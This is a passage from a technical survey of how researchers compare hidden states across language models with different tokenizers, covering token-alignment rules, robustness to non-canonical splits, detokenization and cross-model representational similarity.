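where $d$ is the width of the states and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in each dimension. Mitra and Kumar checked this on random vectors with $d=4096$, $\sigma=1$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert=10$. With these settings the formula gives 0.71 for two sequences of 100 tokens, and 0.79 if the second has 333 tokens, though the vectors have no content at all.

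They then gave four code models the solutions to 164 programming problems in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier work had suggested that such models represent other languages in a Python-like way, so they measured how much closer each language's averaged states were to Python's than to the other languages'. The length ratio (the smallest token count for a problem divided by the largest) explained 52% to 75% of the variation in this "Python proximity" ($R^2$). The depth of the code's syntax tree and the share of common tokens added almost nothing.

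Mitra and Kumar conclude that Python looks central because its solutions use few tokens. But by their own formula, shorter sequences should have lower cosines, which would make Python look less central. The formula does predict the positive coefficient they found, because Python should look closer to the other languages on problems where its solution is nearly as long as the solutions in those languages. The experiment is good evidence that length drives the score, but it doesn't explain why Python would look central.

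Replacing the cosine of averages with CKA on individual tokens mostly removed the length effect. In CodeLlama-7B, the three predictors together explained 13% of the variation instead of 72%, and the standardized coefficient for length went from +0.86 to −0.37. On translated sentence pairs in Mistral-7B, length explained 23% (English–French) and 33% (English–German) of the variation in cosine, but under 1% of the variation in CKA.

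This CKA covered only tokens spelled the same in both texts, and it counted a sentence pair if it had at least three of them. The paper's formula also doesn't subtract each column's average, so the common component can push the score towards 1. The mean CKA for Mistral-7B was 0.9997, but a score that high on a handful of tokens is weak evidence of what the model represents.

All these experiments compare different texts within one model. Mitra and Kumar did not test what the formula implies for two models with different tokenizers. If the formula held exactly, the nearest neighbours of every text would be the longest texts in the collection. Two tokenizers usually agree on which texts are long, so two models could have a high mutual k-NN score on averaged states even if they represented no content similarly. Using texts of similar length would remove most of this effect.

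### The last token of each word

To get more than one pair per text, a researcher can split the text at spaces, find the token in each model that contains the last character of each word, and keep the hidden states at those tokens. In the example, this gives the pairs 12–12 and 20–20. It leaves out the pair after "un", although both models have a state there.

The rule has to assign spaces to words, because tokens such as [ results] include the space before them. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), which matches token probabilities across models, assigns each space to the word after it. White space at the start of a text belongs to no word, so that it does not distort the first word's score.

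Words are a poor unit for some text. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole sentence would count as one word. If a tokenizer has a single token for "New York", its model has no state after "New". *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) rejects word-based matching because tokenizers differ in how they clean up and pre-split text and in which languages they cover. It uses every position where both tokenizers end a token. If one tokenizer produces [ for][m][ula] and the other [ form][ula], they share a boundary after "form", which word-based matching would miss.

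### Shared boundaries

Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *CSD*, find these positions by moving through both token sequences at once:

1. Start where a token of A and a token of B begin at the same character, and take one token from each.
2. If one side ends earlier in the text, add its next token.
3. Repeat until both sides end at the same character. The tokens on each side form a chunk.
4. Check that both sides decode to the same text, then start again with the next tokens.

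For "unbelievable results", the first chunk pairs [un] with [un]. The second starts with [believable] from A and [bel] from B, which end at characters 12 and 5. Because B's token ends earlier, the procedure adds B's next tokens, [iev] (ending at 8) and [able] (ending at 12), and closes the chunk when both sides end at character 12. The third chunk pairs [ results] with [ results].

To compare hidden states, researchers usually keep the state at the last token of each chunk, where each model has processed the whole chunk. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* uses shared token starts instead, because it varies how much context comes before a chosen point. Shared starts would be the wrong choice for comparing the states of the tokens themselves, because tokens that start together can end at different points. For example, [believable] and [bel] start at the same character, but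 the state at [believable] covers seven more characters.

The decoded texts may differ slightly even when the chunks cover the same characters. Yang and colleagues ignore white space at the edges and convert both texts to one standard Unicode form, so that "é" counts as the same whether it is one character or an "e" plus an accent. They match special tokens by role, such as start or end of text. They leave out chunks that still don't match, but keep their tokens in the context of later chunks.

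*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) matched four models at once, using more lenient rules that also ignored case and skipped special tokens and whitespace-only tokens. Matching by decoded text causes trouble when a tokenizer splits one character into several byte tokens, because an incomplete character decodes to a placeholder symbol. The chunk then has to grow until the character is complete. *SharedSAE* capped chunks at 16 tokens, and only 9 of about 11,500 stretches of educational web text hit the cap. Seven contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao writing, and the other two contained 17-digit codes, which Qwen3 and Gemma-3 split into single digits.

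*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a two-model version of this method and aligned 99.2% of 1,000 texts for Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, and 99.1% for GPT-OSS and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3. Most failures were chats with curly quotation marks, emoji or box-drawing characters. When alignment fails, the method keeps the positions already matched and drops the rest of the text.

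Most positions survive when both models have ordinary subword tokenizers. Ognev and colleagues kept between 91.1% and 93.3% of the tokens of Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, even though all four models had to share each boundary. For pairs of models, Yang and colleagues counted how many chunks had exactly one token on each side:

| Tokenizers | One-to-one chunks |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 | 98.17% |
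| Llama-3.2 and Phi-4-mini | 97.05% |
| Gemma-3 and Qwen3 | 90.55% |
| Gemma-3 and Phi-4-mini | 89.75% |

A byte-level model has a boundary after every byte, so it shares all the subword model's boundaries, but most of its own states have no match. For "unbelievable results", it would have 20 states, and only three would line up with tokenizer A's boundaries. In the worst case, two tokenizers share no boundary before the end of the text, so the whole text is one chunk.

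Other ways of counting give very different numbers. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) reports an "exact match" rate of only 0.23 for Gemma-3 and Qwen3, against 0.925 for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. This rate is the share of tokens that match at corresponding positions. If "corresponding positions" means the same place in the two token lists, one extra token near the start of a text shifts every later token out of alignment.

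They also report that Gemma-3 and Qwen3 share only 6% of their combined vocabulary, while Yang and colleagues' counts imply about 30%. For Llama and Qwen, the two papers' figures are close, at 64% and 63%. Gemma's vocabulary file marks a space with a different symbol from Qwen's, so comparing the stored spellings without decoding them first would produce this kind of gap. A low match rate may therefore reflect how tokens are stored as well as where the tokenizer splits the text.

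When most positions survive matching, an average over them may mostly reflect places where the tokenizers agreed anyway. This is true of Ognev and colleagues' data, where 93.0% of the chunks were a single token in all four models. A researcher can test whether similarity holds when the tokenizers split text differently by scoring the multi-token chunks separately.

Two token sequences that end at the same point in the text can still carry different information about what comes next, because a token such as [ dog] can hint at the next letter in one vocabulary but not in the other. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) can reduce this problem when comparing probabilities by using only chunks after which the teacher gives enough probability to a token that starts with white space. It uses all chunks when comparing hidden states.

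### The first token that ends at or after this one

Shared boundaries leave some tokens without a partner. Gorbett and Jana, who fitted affine maps between the final hidden states of different models, used a rule that gives every token one. For each token in the starting model, it picks the first token in the other model that ends at the same character or later. If $e_i$ is the character where token $i$ ends in the starting model and $e'_k$ is where token $k$ ends in the other, the partner is

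$$j=\arg\min_k\{e'_k : e'_k\ge e_i\}$$

From A to B, this rule gives 2→2, 12→12 and 20→20, and leaves B's states at 5 and 8 unused. The result is the same as with shared boundaries, because B has a boundary everywhere A does. From B to A, the rule gives 2→2, 5→12, 8→12, 12→12 and 20→20, so B's state after "unbel" is now paired with a state computed from seven more characters.

This lookahead can distort a map fitted in either direction. In a map from A's states to B's, three pairs have the same input, A's state at character 12, but different targets. The map that fits them best by least squares outputs the average of the three targets, which makes it less accurate even for the exact pair, 12–12. A map from B's states to A's has to produce a state for "unbelievable" from one computed from only "unbel". It can do this only as far as the rest of the word is predictable, so the quality of the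 fit partly measures how predictable the text is.

Lookahead can also make a map seem better than it is. Suppose the researcher gives both models the full text and tests whether A's mapped state predicts B's next token. After "unbel" the correct token is [iev], and A's state at 12 was computed from text that already includes those letters. When the combined model generates new text, those letters have not been written yet, so the map loses this advantage.

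Repeating a state can also distort similarity scores. The rule uses A's state at 12 three times, so with $k=2$ the nearest neighbours of each copy are the other two. If B's states at 5, 8 and 12 also lie close together because they belong to the same word in the same sentence, mutual k-NN counts full agreement for all three. The score is then high only because neighbouring positions within B resemble each other. If B's states lie far apart, the copies lower the score.

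The number of pairs with lookahead depends on the tokenizers and on which model is the source. Yang and colleagues' counts imply that at least 6 tokens per 100 chunks have no exact partner when going from Gemma-3 to Qwen3, compared with at least about 0.2 from Llama-3.2 to Qwen3. If the source model reads bytes and the other model averages four bytes per token, three quarters of the pairs have lookahead. In Gorbett and Jana's main text, the rule puts the source model ahead, but in their appendix it puts the target model ahead, so it is unclear which bias applies to their maps.

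*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) splits a token's log-probability among the other model's tokens in proportion to the characters they share. If one model has the single token [believable] and the other has [bel], [iev] and [able], those three would get 3/10, 3/10 and 4/10 of its log-probability, and the total would stay the same. Hidden states can't be split this way, because no fixed part of the vector for [believable] corresponds to "bel".

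### Edit-distance alignment

Some methods match tokens by spelling, without using their positions in the text. *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (2024), which trains one model on the combined predictions of several, uses dynamic programming to find how to turn one token sequence into another with the least editing. This method can pair tokens with different spellings, such as "get" and "gets". In an example from *FedMKT* (2024), the Llama 2 tokens [util] and [ize] both map to BLOOM's [utilize].

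A simple version shows how this works and how it can fail. The distance between two tokens is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one into the other. Each cell below adds the distance for its own pair to the smallest total among the cells to its left, above it and diagonally above left.

| | [un] | [bel] | [iev] | [able] | [ results] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
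| **[un]** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 17 |
| **[believable]** | 10 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 19 |
| **[ results]** | 17 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 12 |

The alignment with the lowest total edit distance has a total of 12. Tracing it back from the bottom right shows that it pairs [ results] with [ results] and [able] with [believable], but [iev] and [bel] with [un]. The correct alignment, which matches all three pieces of "believable" to the whole word, has a total of 20. Its total is higher because turning one short token into another takes few edits, even when they have no letters in common, while turning a short token into a long one takes many.

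Matching by edit distance keeps every token and tolerates differences in accents, spacing or case, since each adds only an edit or two. But a byte token that holds part of a character has no ordinary spelling, so its edit distance to other tokens is largely arbitrary. Special tokens need a separate match by role. *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion* (2025) searches more broadly over possible pairings. But when both models receive exactly the same string, character positions show which tokens cover the same text, so there is little reason to guess from the spelling.

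### Choosing a rule

The last token of each text is the safest choice for testing whether two models arrange whole texts in the same way. Averaging over tokens can also work if the texts have similar lengths. For questions about word meaning, the last token of each word is a natural choice in languages that separate words with spaces.

Shared boundaries are the best default for mapping between hidden states or comparing them layer by layer within texts, because both models have processed the same text at those points. The "ends at or after" rule is useful when every token needs a partner, but the researcher should state which model has processed more text and leave inexact pairs out of the evaluation. Edit distance makes most sense for combining predictions when the tokenizers have changed the text so much that character positions no longer correspond.

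## One model reading the same text split in different ways

A trained model can process splits that its tokenizer never produces, as long as every piece is in its vocabulary. If model A's vocabulary also contains [bel], [iev] and [able], a researcher can bypass the tokenizer and feed in those three tokens instead of [believable]. The text and weights stay the same, so any difference between the hidden states at character 12 comes from the split, whereas a difference between two models could also come from their weights.

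The input is unfamiliar to the model, though. The formula for a perfect token model is undefined here, because it would divide by the probability of seeing these tokens, which is zero. This makes the test harsher in one respect than a comparison with model B, which was trained on [bel][iev][able]. The test is more lenient in another, because the same weights process both splits and already contain a vector for the whole word, which model B may lack.

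### How word pieces become a word

In a GPT-style model, the last piece of a word is the first position with access to the whole word. Researchers use the term "detokenization" for combining the pieces at this position. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found signs of it by examining only the weights, without running a model.

Two studies from 2024 established roughly where it happens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* found that at the last token of a multi-token word, the early layers discard information about the tokens before it. Its list of sequences that behave like single units includes "hydroxyl" and "reticulum", but also "thank you for your understanding" and code fragments.

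In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) randomly split words that are single tokens for Llama-2-7B into two to five pieces. At each layer, they checked which token's input embedding best matched the hidden state at the last piece. From about layer 8, the best match was usually the original word, and accuracy peaked at over 80% in layer 15 of 32. It then fell, possibly because later layers represent the next token instead. For 93% of the words, at least one layer gave the right match.

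Words that the tokenizer itself splits have no single embedding to match. Kaplan and colleagues tested these words by inserting the hidden state of the last piece into a new prompt and asking the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the whole word in 64% of cases, though it had never received such a vector as input. For 23% of the words, the model could not repeat the word from any layer's state.

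The most detailed later test is in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), which compared the hidden state at the last piece of a split word with the state the same model computes for the unsplit word, using cosine similarity at layer 30 of Llama-2-7B. The similarity depended heavily on the pieces: it was 0.94 for "folder" split after "fo", but only 0.51 for "food" split at the same point. Even a split that follows the grammar can change the model's predictions. After [ad][vanced], the model made nearly the same predictions as after the single token, but after [advance][d] it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word.

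To find the responsible components, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones and copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed one. For example, [po][or] gives a good vector for "poor", but [err][or] gives a bad one for "error". The second token is the same, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap on average. This raised the failed run's similarity to the vector of the successfully split word from about 0.43 to about 0.71, where 0.95 would be a complete success.

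In pairs that share the first token, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of layer 1's feed-forward network, the small network that processes each position separately, closed 53%. Attention thus carries information about the earlier piece to the last position, and the feed-forward network combines it with the piece already there. Longer words take more layers, as copying the state closed 80% of the gap after layer 2 for words of two pieces but only after layer 6 for words of six.

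These depths are much shallower than the layer 15 reported by Kaplan and colleagues because the two experiments measure different things. By layer 2, the hidden state contains enough information for the remaining layers to reach the right vector, but its similarity to the word's input embedding peaks much later.

Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieval from an inner lexicon. When they removed the few feed-forward updates that matched the whole word, the share of words they could read from the hidden states fell from 85% to 18%. Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled up the feed-forward output of layer 1 and saw similarity rise smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that looking up a stored entry would have produced a jump. Their result is good evidence about layer 1, but the retrieval that Kaplan and colleagues describe starts a few layers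 later.

All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested showed the same division of labour, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, closed 80% of the gap within one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten layers. A comparison of two models' early layers may therefore pair a model that has finished assembling a word with one that has not.

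### One character at a time

The most extreme split gives every character its own token. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions split this way. At each layer, they listed the five tokens whose input embeddings best matched the hidden state at each character. The recovery score is the share of the question's canonical tokens that appear anywhere in these lists. The table gives each model's best layer on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

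| Model | Best recovery score | Accuracy, canonical split | Change with characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | −3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | −35.8 points |

The models use the recovered words. Accuracy dropped sharply when Yang and colleagues removed the direction of each canonical token from the states of its characters starting in an early layer, but starting in a late layer had little effect. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers lowered the recovery score.

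But a model with a high score can still lose a lot of accuracy. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. It recovered most of them in later layers, where removing them made little difference, but removing the quarter or so that it recovered early did great damage. Gemma and Qwen kept their accuracy about equally well despite very different scores. Qwen may represent words in a form that a search of the input embeddings misses, or it may need to represent fewer of them. Either way, two separately trained models can handle a split in different ways, so evidence from inside one model cannot show that two models arrive at the same representation.

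### How much performance survives

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, with the questions split at random or into characters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) ran a similar test on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows each model's score on the re-split text as a share of its score with canonical tokenization.

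| Test | Model | Random split | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

These percentages make the weaker models look better than they are, because guessing alone earns part of the score on multiple-choice questions. On COPA, which has two options per question, guessing scores about 50%. OLMo-2 fell from 93.8% to 60.2% when the text was split into individual characters, so it kept 64% of its score but only 23% of its lead over guessing.

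Llama-3.1-8B did worse in the multilingual test. The tasks differ, so language may not explain the whole gap, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found English more stable than most other languages within their test. Most of the loss remained when they used only splits with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one, so longer input is not the main cause.

A different split can even help when a task depends on the characters inside a token. Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so "1000000" becomes [100][000][0]. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting words into characters raised accuracy on counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%.

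Models without instruction tuning wrote garbled text full of misspellings when given a question split into characters. Yet the base version of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat a split word correctly 91% of the time, almost as often as the tuned version. Neither version did much better than chance at telling a correctly spelled but oddly split word from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions recognise the word but treat it as misspelled, and that the base model continues in the same style while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the question looks like. If they are right, the hidden states encode both the word and some information about how it was split.

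In code, an ordinary edit can change how the text is split. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of adding a space after the dot in ".factorial", which changes the tokens from [.factor][ial] to [.][ factorial] without changing what the program does. Across such edits, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse in 6.09% of affected cases. This is weaker evidence about tokenization because the edit also changes the text.

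### Distances between hidden states

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) fed programming problems to successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and measured how far other splits of the text moved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The average shift never reached zero, but it shrank during training in every layer they show except the last, where it grew. The model thus learned to treat different splits more alike, though its training text contained only canonical ones.

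Some of the growth in distance at the last layer may be a change of scale. Jain and colleagues measured raw distances, and the last layer differs from the one before it only by a normalization step, which rescales the vectors. Other evidence suggests that the split still matters at the end of the network. Ghosh and Jyothi used final hidden states to match sentences with their translations, and random splits made the matching less accurate in all three of their models.

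Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, avoid the problem of scale by giving every vector length one. They took the 1,000 most common English words and drew 50 random splits of each. If $h_\ell(v)$ is the hidden state at the last token of split $v$ after layer $\ell$, and $v^c$ is the canonical split, the distance is

$$d_\ell(v,v^c)=\left\lVert\frac{h_\ell(v)}{\lVert h_\ell(v)\rVert}-\frac{h_\ell(v^c)}{\lVert h_\ell(v^c)\rVert}\right\rVert$$

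This distance equals $\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two states, so it ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 2 when they point in opposite directions. The similarities of 0.94 for "folder" and 0.51 for "food" correspond to distances of 0.35 and 0.99.

Steger and colleagues averaged the distance over all words and splits at each layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the letters in words, such as which option ends in "o". Fine-tuning on canonical splits did not reduce the average distance below that of the original model, but fine-tuning on random splits did, especially in the deeper layers. The early layers of the original model therefore cannot have completely removed the differences between splits, because the deeper layers still had some distance left to reduce.

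Shorter distances could also mean that the states of all words had moved closer together. The measure doesn't compare different words, so it can't rule this out. The letter task alone cannot have caused the shorter distances, since canonical fine-tuning on the same task had no such effect. The average also hides differences between splits as large as the one between "folder" and "food".

### Training on random splits

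The shorter distances came with better answers. After canonical fine-tuning, the Llama model scored 94.0% on the letter questions, but its score fell by 29.8 points when Steger and colleagues split the questions at random. When the fine-tuning data had one random split for every two tokens, it scored 94.8% and lost half a point on the randomly split questions.

A model that performs well on average can still fail badly on the worst split. When Steger and colleagues searched for splits that favoured a wrong answer, the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on canonical splits fell to 6.1%. With fine-tuning on splits sampled uniformly from all possible ones, accuracy was 69.6%, still well below the canonical score.

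The benefit was much smaller on a broader task. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, using 30 differently split copies of each, and tested it in all their languages. Accuracy on random splits rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but training on 30 identical canonical copies instead raised it to 73.7%. Canonical accuracy also rose, so the relative loss from a random split stayed at about 8.6%. Most of the gain seems to come from further training on the task, though Ghosh and Jyothi call the method effective.

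Using random splits from the start of training makes a model worse at predicting canonical text. Steger and colleagues pretrained a 50-million-parameter model with and without random splits and measured perplexity (2 to the power of the average bits per token; lower is better). Training on random splits cut perplexity from 475 to 30 on text with one random split for every two tokens. On canonical text, it raised perplexity from 30 to 53, because the model also had to assign probability to the many other ways of splitting what comes next. Fine-tuning can avoid this problem by splitting only the question at random and keeping the answer canonical.

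## Similarity measured across released models, layer by layer

The simplest way to find out whether separately trained models represent text alike is to give the same texts to models from different makers and compare their hidden states. These models differ in training data and architecture as well as tokenizer. If two of them agree, they do so despite their different tokenizers, but any of these differences could cause a disagreement.

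### Twenty-four models and 2,048 web texts

Wolfram and Schein made the most systematic comparison of this kind. They compared 24 open models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. All but one, Falcon Mamba, are transformers. Of the 276 possible pairs, 216 combine models from different makers.

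Wolfram and Schein ran each model on the same 2,048 web texts, mostly news articles. They used only the last-token states, which avoids matching positions inside the texts. For each pair of models, they computed mutual k-NN with *k* = 10 between every layer of one and every layer of the other. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so this pair yields a grid of 1,344 scores.

Within a single model, a text's nearest neighbours differed between distant layers. For a text about ice climbing, the ten nearest neighbours at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B included none of the ten from layer 10. Between models, the high scores lay along the diagonal of the grid, so the most similar layers were at roughly the same relative depth. Neighbours changed from layer to layer, so the high scores do not come merely from texts so alike that any layer of any model would pair them. Scores along the diagonal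 were about as high for middle layers as for early and late ones.

Layers match only approximately by relative depth. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32, but their early layers correspond almost one to one, while a long middle stretch of the larger model corresponds to a few layers of the smaller. Wolfram and Schein report that the near one-to-one match generally holds for the first 15 to 20 layers, even though layer 15 is 19% of the way through an 80-layer model and 47% of the way through a 32-layer one. They suggest that parsing the input takes a similar number of layers in any model, and that larger models use their extra layers for more abstract work.

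To test the diagonal pattern, they compared the average score in a band around the diagonal with the average elsewhere. If the deeper model has $n$ layers and the shallower has $m$, the band pairs layer $j$ of the shallower model with layers $j$ to $j+n-m$ of the deeper one. An ordinary *t*-test would overstate the evidence because adjacent scores are not independent, since adjacent layers of a model resemble each other.

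Wolfram and Schein therefore used a block bootstrap. They cut each grid into overlapping blocks of 5 by 5 scores and built 100,000 new grids from randomly chosen blocks. The new grids keep the similarity between adjacent scores but lose the large-scale pattern. The *p*-value is the share of new grids in which the band stands out at least as much as in the real grid. Every pair passed the test. The largest *p*-value was 4.84 × 10⁻³ with 5 by 5 blocks and 0.0154 with 10 by 10 blocks.

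The test is much stricter for some pairs than for others, because the band covers $n-m+1$ layers of the deeper model for each layer of the shallower one. The band is one layer for two models of equal depth, 11 of 42 layers for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 65 of 80 for an 80-layer and a 16-layer model. In the last case, passing the test mainly shows that early layers of one model do not resemble late layers of the other. The position of the most similar layer is better evidence for relative depth, and it stayed fairly close to the proportional position in all pairs.

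These results show that models from different makers can have similar hidden representations without sharing a tokenizer, but not how much the tokenizer matters, because that would require comparing models that differ only in their tokenizers. Shani and colleagues found that many popular vocabularies overlap by more than 60%, so the tokenizers may not have been very different.

### Agreement on surface cues

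A last-token state may depend more on how a text ends than on what it is about. In the ice-climbing example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours, but those texts had little to do with climbing, and many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Two models could easily match on such a cue whatever their tokenizers. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six neighbours, and Wolfram and Schein found no obvious cue there, though they accept that one may exist.

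They also tested random strings of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks. Early and late layers of different models still agreed on many neighbours, because these layers tended to group strings that ended in the same few characters, such as "Uc". The middle layers did not agree. Surface cues can thus produce agreement between models with different tokenizers, even in late layers, but here they did not produce the diagonal pattern seen on web text.

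A diagonal could still appear if different cues dominated at different depths. Wolfram and Schein reply that one would then have to explain why separately trained models use the same cues at the same depths. Such agreement would be a form of convergence, but weaker evidence that the models represent meaning alike. Comparing each layer's neighbours with neighbours chosen using only the last few words would test the cue explanation more directly.

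In an experiment with translated books, one model processed passages in English and the other processed the same passages in German, which removed most of the shared wording. Agreement was lower than within one language, but a weak diagonal remained, and middle layers were more similar to one another than to early or late layers. Names, numbers and some punctuation survive translation, so a few surface cues remained, but this is still the best evidence in the study that part of the agreement concerns content. It is also a harder test than a change of tokenizer, because nearly all the words differ as well as how they are split.

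### The Platonic representation hypothesis and its critics

Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known explanation for such agreement, the Platonic representation hypothesis that networks converge on a shared model of the reality behind their data. They argue that fewer representations suit a model that has to solve many tasks, and that a larger model is more likely to find the best one. Among the 78 vision models they tested, the more capable ones had representations more similar to one another. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia.

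The later dispute is mostly about images and text, but it matters for comparing language models because both comparisons use the same scores. Gröger and colleagues showed that a model's width and depth can raise these scores even without real similarity.

The effect of width is easy to calculate for random data. Suppose that each of two models has $n$ vectors of width $d$, filled with independent random numbers of equal variance. The numerator of linear CKA is then about $nd^2$ and the denominator about $nd(n+d)$, so

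$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{n+d}$$

The table compares this value with the chance level of mutual k-NN, which does not depend on width.

| Number of texts | CKA, width 1,536 | CKA, width 4,096 | Mutual k-NN, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.013 |
| 2,048 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.001 |

Real hidden states vary mostly in a limited number of directions, so their chance level is lower than the table's, but researchers have to measure it for each pair of models. When researchers report only the best score over all pairs of layers, deeper models will tend to score higher by chance because they have more pairs. Models with 80 and 46 layers have 3,680 pairs, while models with 16 and 18 layers have 288.

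Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each vector from one model with the other model's vector for a randomly chosen text, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. They set a real score to zero unless it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. When they report the best score over all layers, they also take the best score over all layers in each shuffle.

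After this correction, the trend towards greater agreement between vision and language models largely disappeared for global scores such as CKA. Agreement remained on which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other. Their criticism hardly applies to the grid results of Wolfram and Schein, who used a neighbour score and examined the whole grid instead of its highest value.

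Neighbour scores depend on the size of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, agreement between a vision model and a language model with *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 on 1,024 captioned images to 0.008 on 15 million. In a small collection, the two models may share a neighbour that is only roughly similar, because nothing closer is available. Agreement was stable when *k* was instead set to 1% of the collection. The paper concludes that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

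For pairs of models that work with the same kind of data, scores stayed much higher, between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. But the paper's example of a language pair is OpenLlama-3B and OpenLlama-13B, two sizes of one model, so that comparison doesn't test different tokenizers.

Its captions of ImageNet photographs provide a better one. For each class of object, the paper ranked all pairs of captions by how far apart their representations were in each language model. Rank correlations between six models from several families were 0.94 to 0.98. This is strong agreement on fine distinctions, though some of it may come from the wording of the captions, which was the same for all six models.

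Wolfram and Schein use fairly coarse neighbourhoods by these standards, since ten neighbours are about 0.5% of their collection. The diagonal also appeared with a single neighbour, so coarseness is less likely to be the whole explanation. Repeating their grids with millions of texts would show how much of the agreement between model families remains.

The latest reply, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026), defends part of the original claim. Across 21 language models, those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to agree more closely with a vision model. The correlation was 0.66 on detailed captions written by people and 0.46 on the short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, so poor captions may have hidden some of the trend.

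Herbst and colleagues also compared language models layer by layer. On the Wikipedia captions, the similarity between the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B and the text-embedding model NV-Embed-v2 reached about 0.5 across many early and middle layers. The highest score between a language model and a vision model in the same set of grids was 0.143. Pairs of general-purpose language models were often most similar in later layers, but the final layer never gave the highest score in the grids the paper discusses.

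The hidden states were averaged over each caption, so similar caption lengths may have raised the scores between language models. The results still suggest that a researcher who compares only final layers may miss much of the agreement between models.

### Single words

Whole texts contain many tokens, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a particular split. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared models on single English words. Their language models were two sizes each of Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. For each word, they averaged the middle-layer states of its tokens. They then measured mutual k-NN with *k* = 10 in successive groups of 500 words, from common to rare.

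Models from different families agreed more on common words, and agreement fell almost linearly as $1/\sqrt{f}$ increased, where $f$ is the word's frequency. Random error in an average of $n$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so Bangachev and colleagues interpret the pattern as noise. A word that appears less often in a model's training data gets a less precise vector, and the errors of two models are unlikely to coincide.

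Tokenization could also explain the lower agreement on rare words, since tokenizers are more likely to split these words and two tokenizers may split the same word differently. To test this, Bangachev and colleagues repeated the analysis using only words that are a single token in every model, so there were no pieces to combine or average. Agreement still fell as words became rarer, so different splits cannot be the whole cause of the decline.

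This is the most direct control for the tokenizer in any of these studies. It shows that models can represent a word differently even when their tokenizers treat it identically, but not how much a different split adds to that difference. Measuring that would require comparing equally common words, some that both tokenizers keep whole and some that only one splits.

In the same experiments, subtracting each model's average vector before looking for neighbours increased agreement for nearly every pair of models, including pairs of vision and language models. This average differs between models, so studies that don't subtract it may understate how similarly two models arrange the same inputs.

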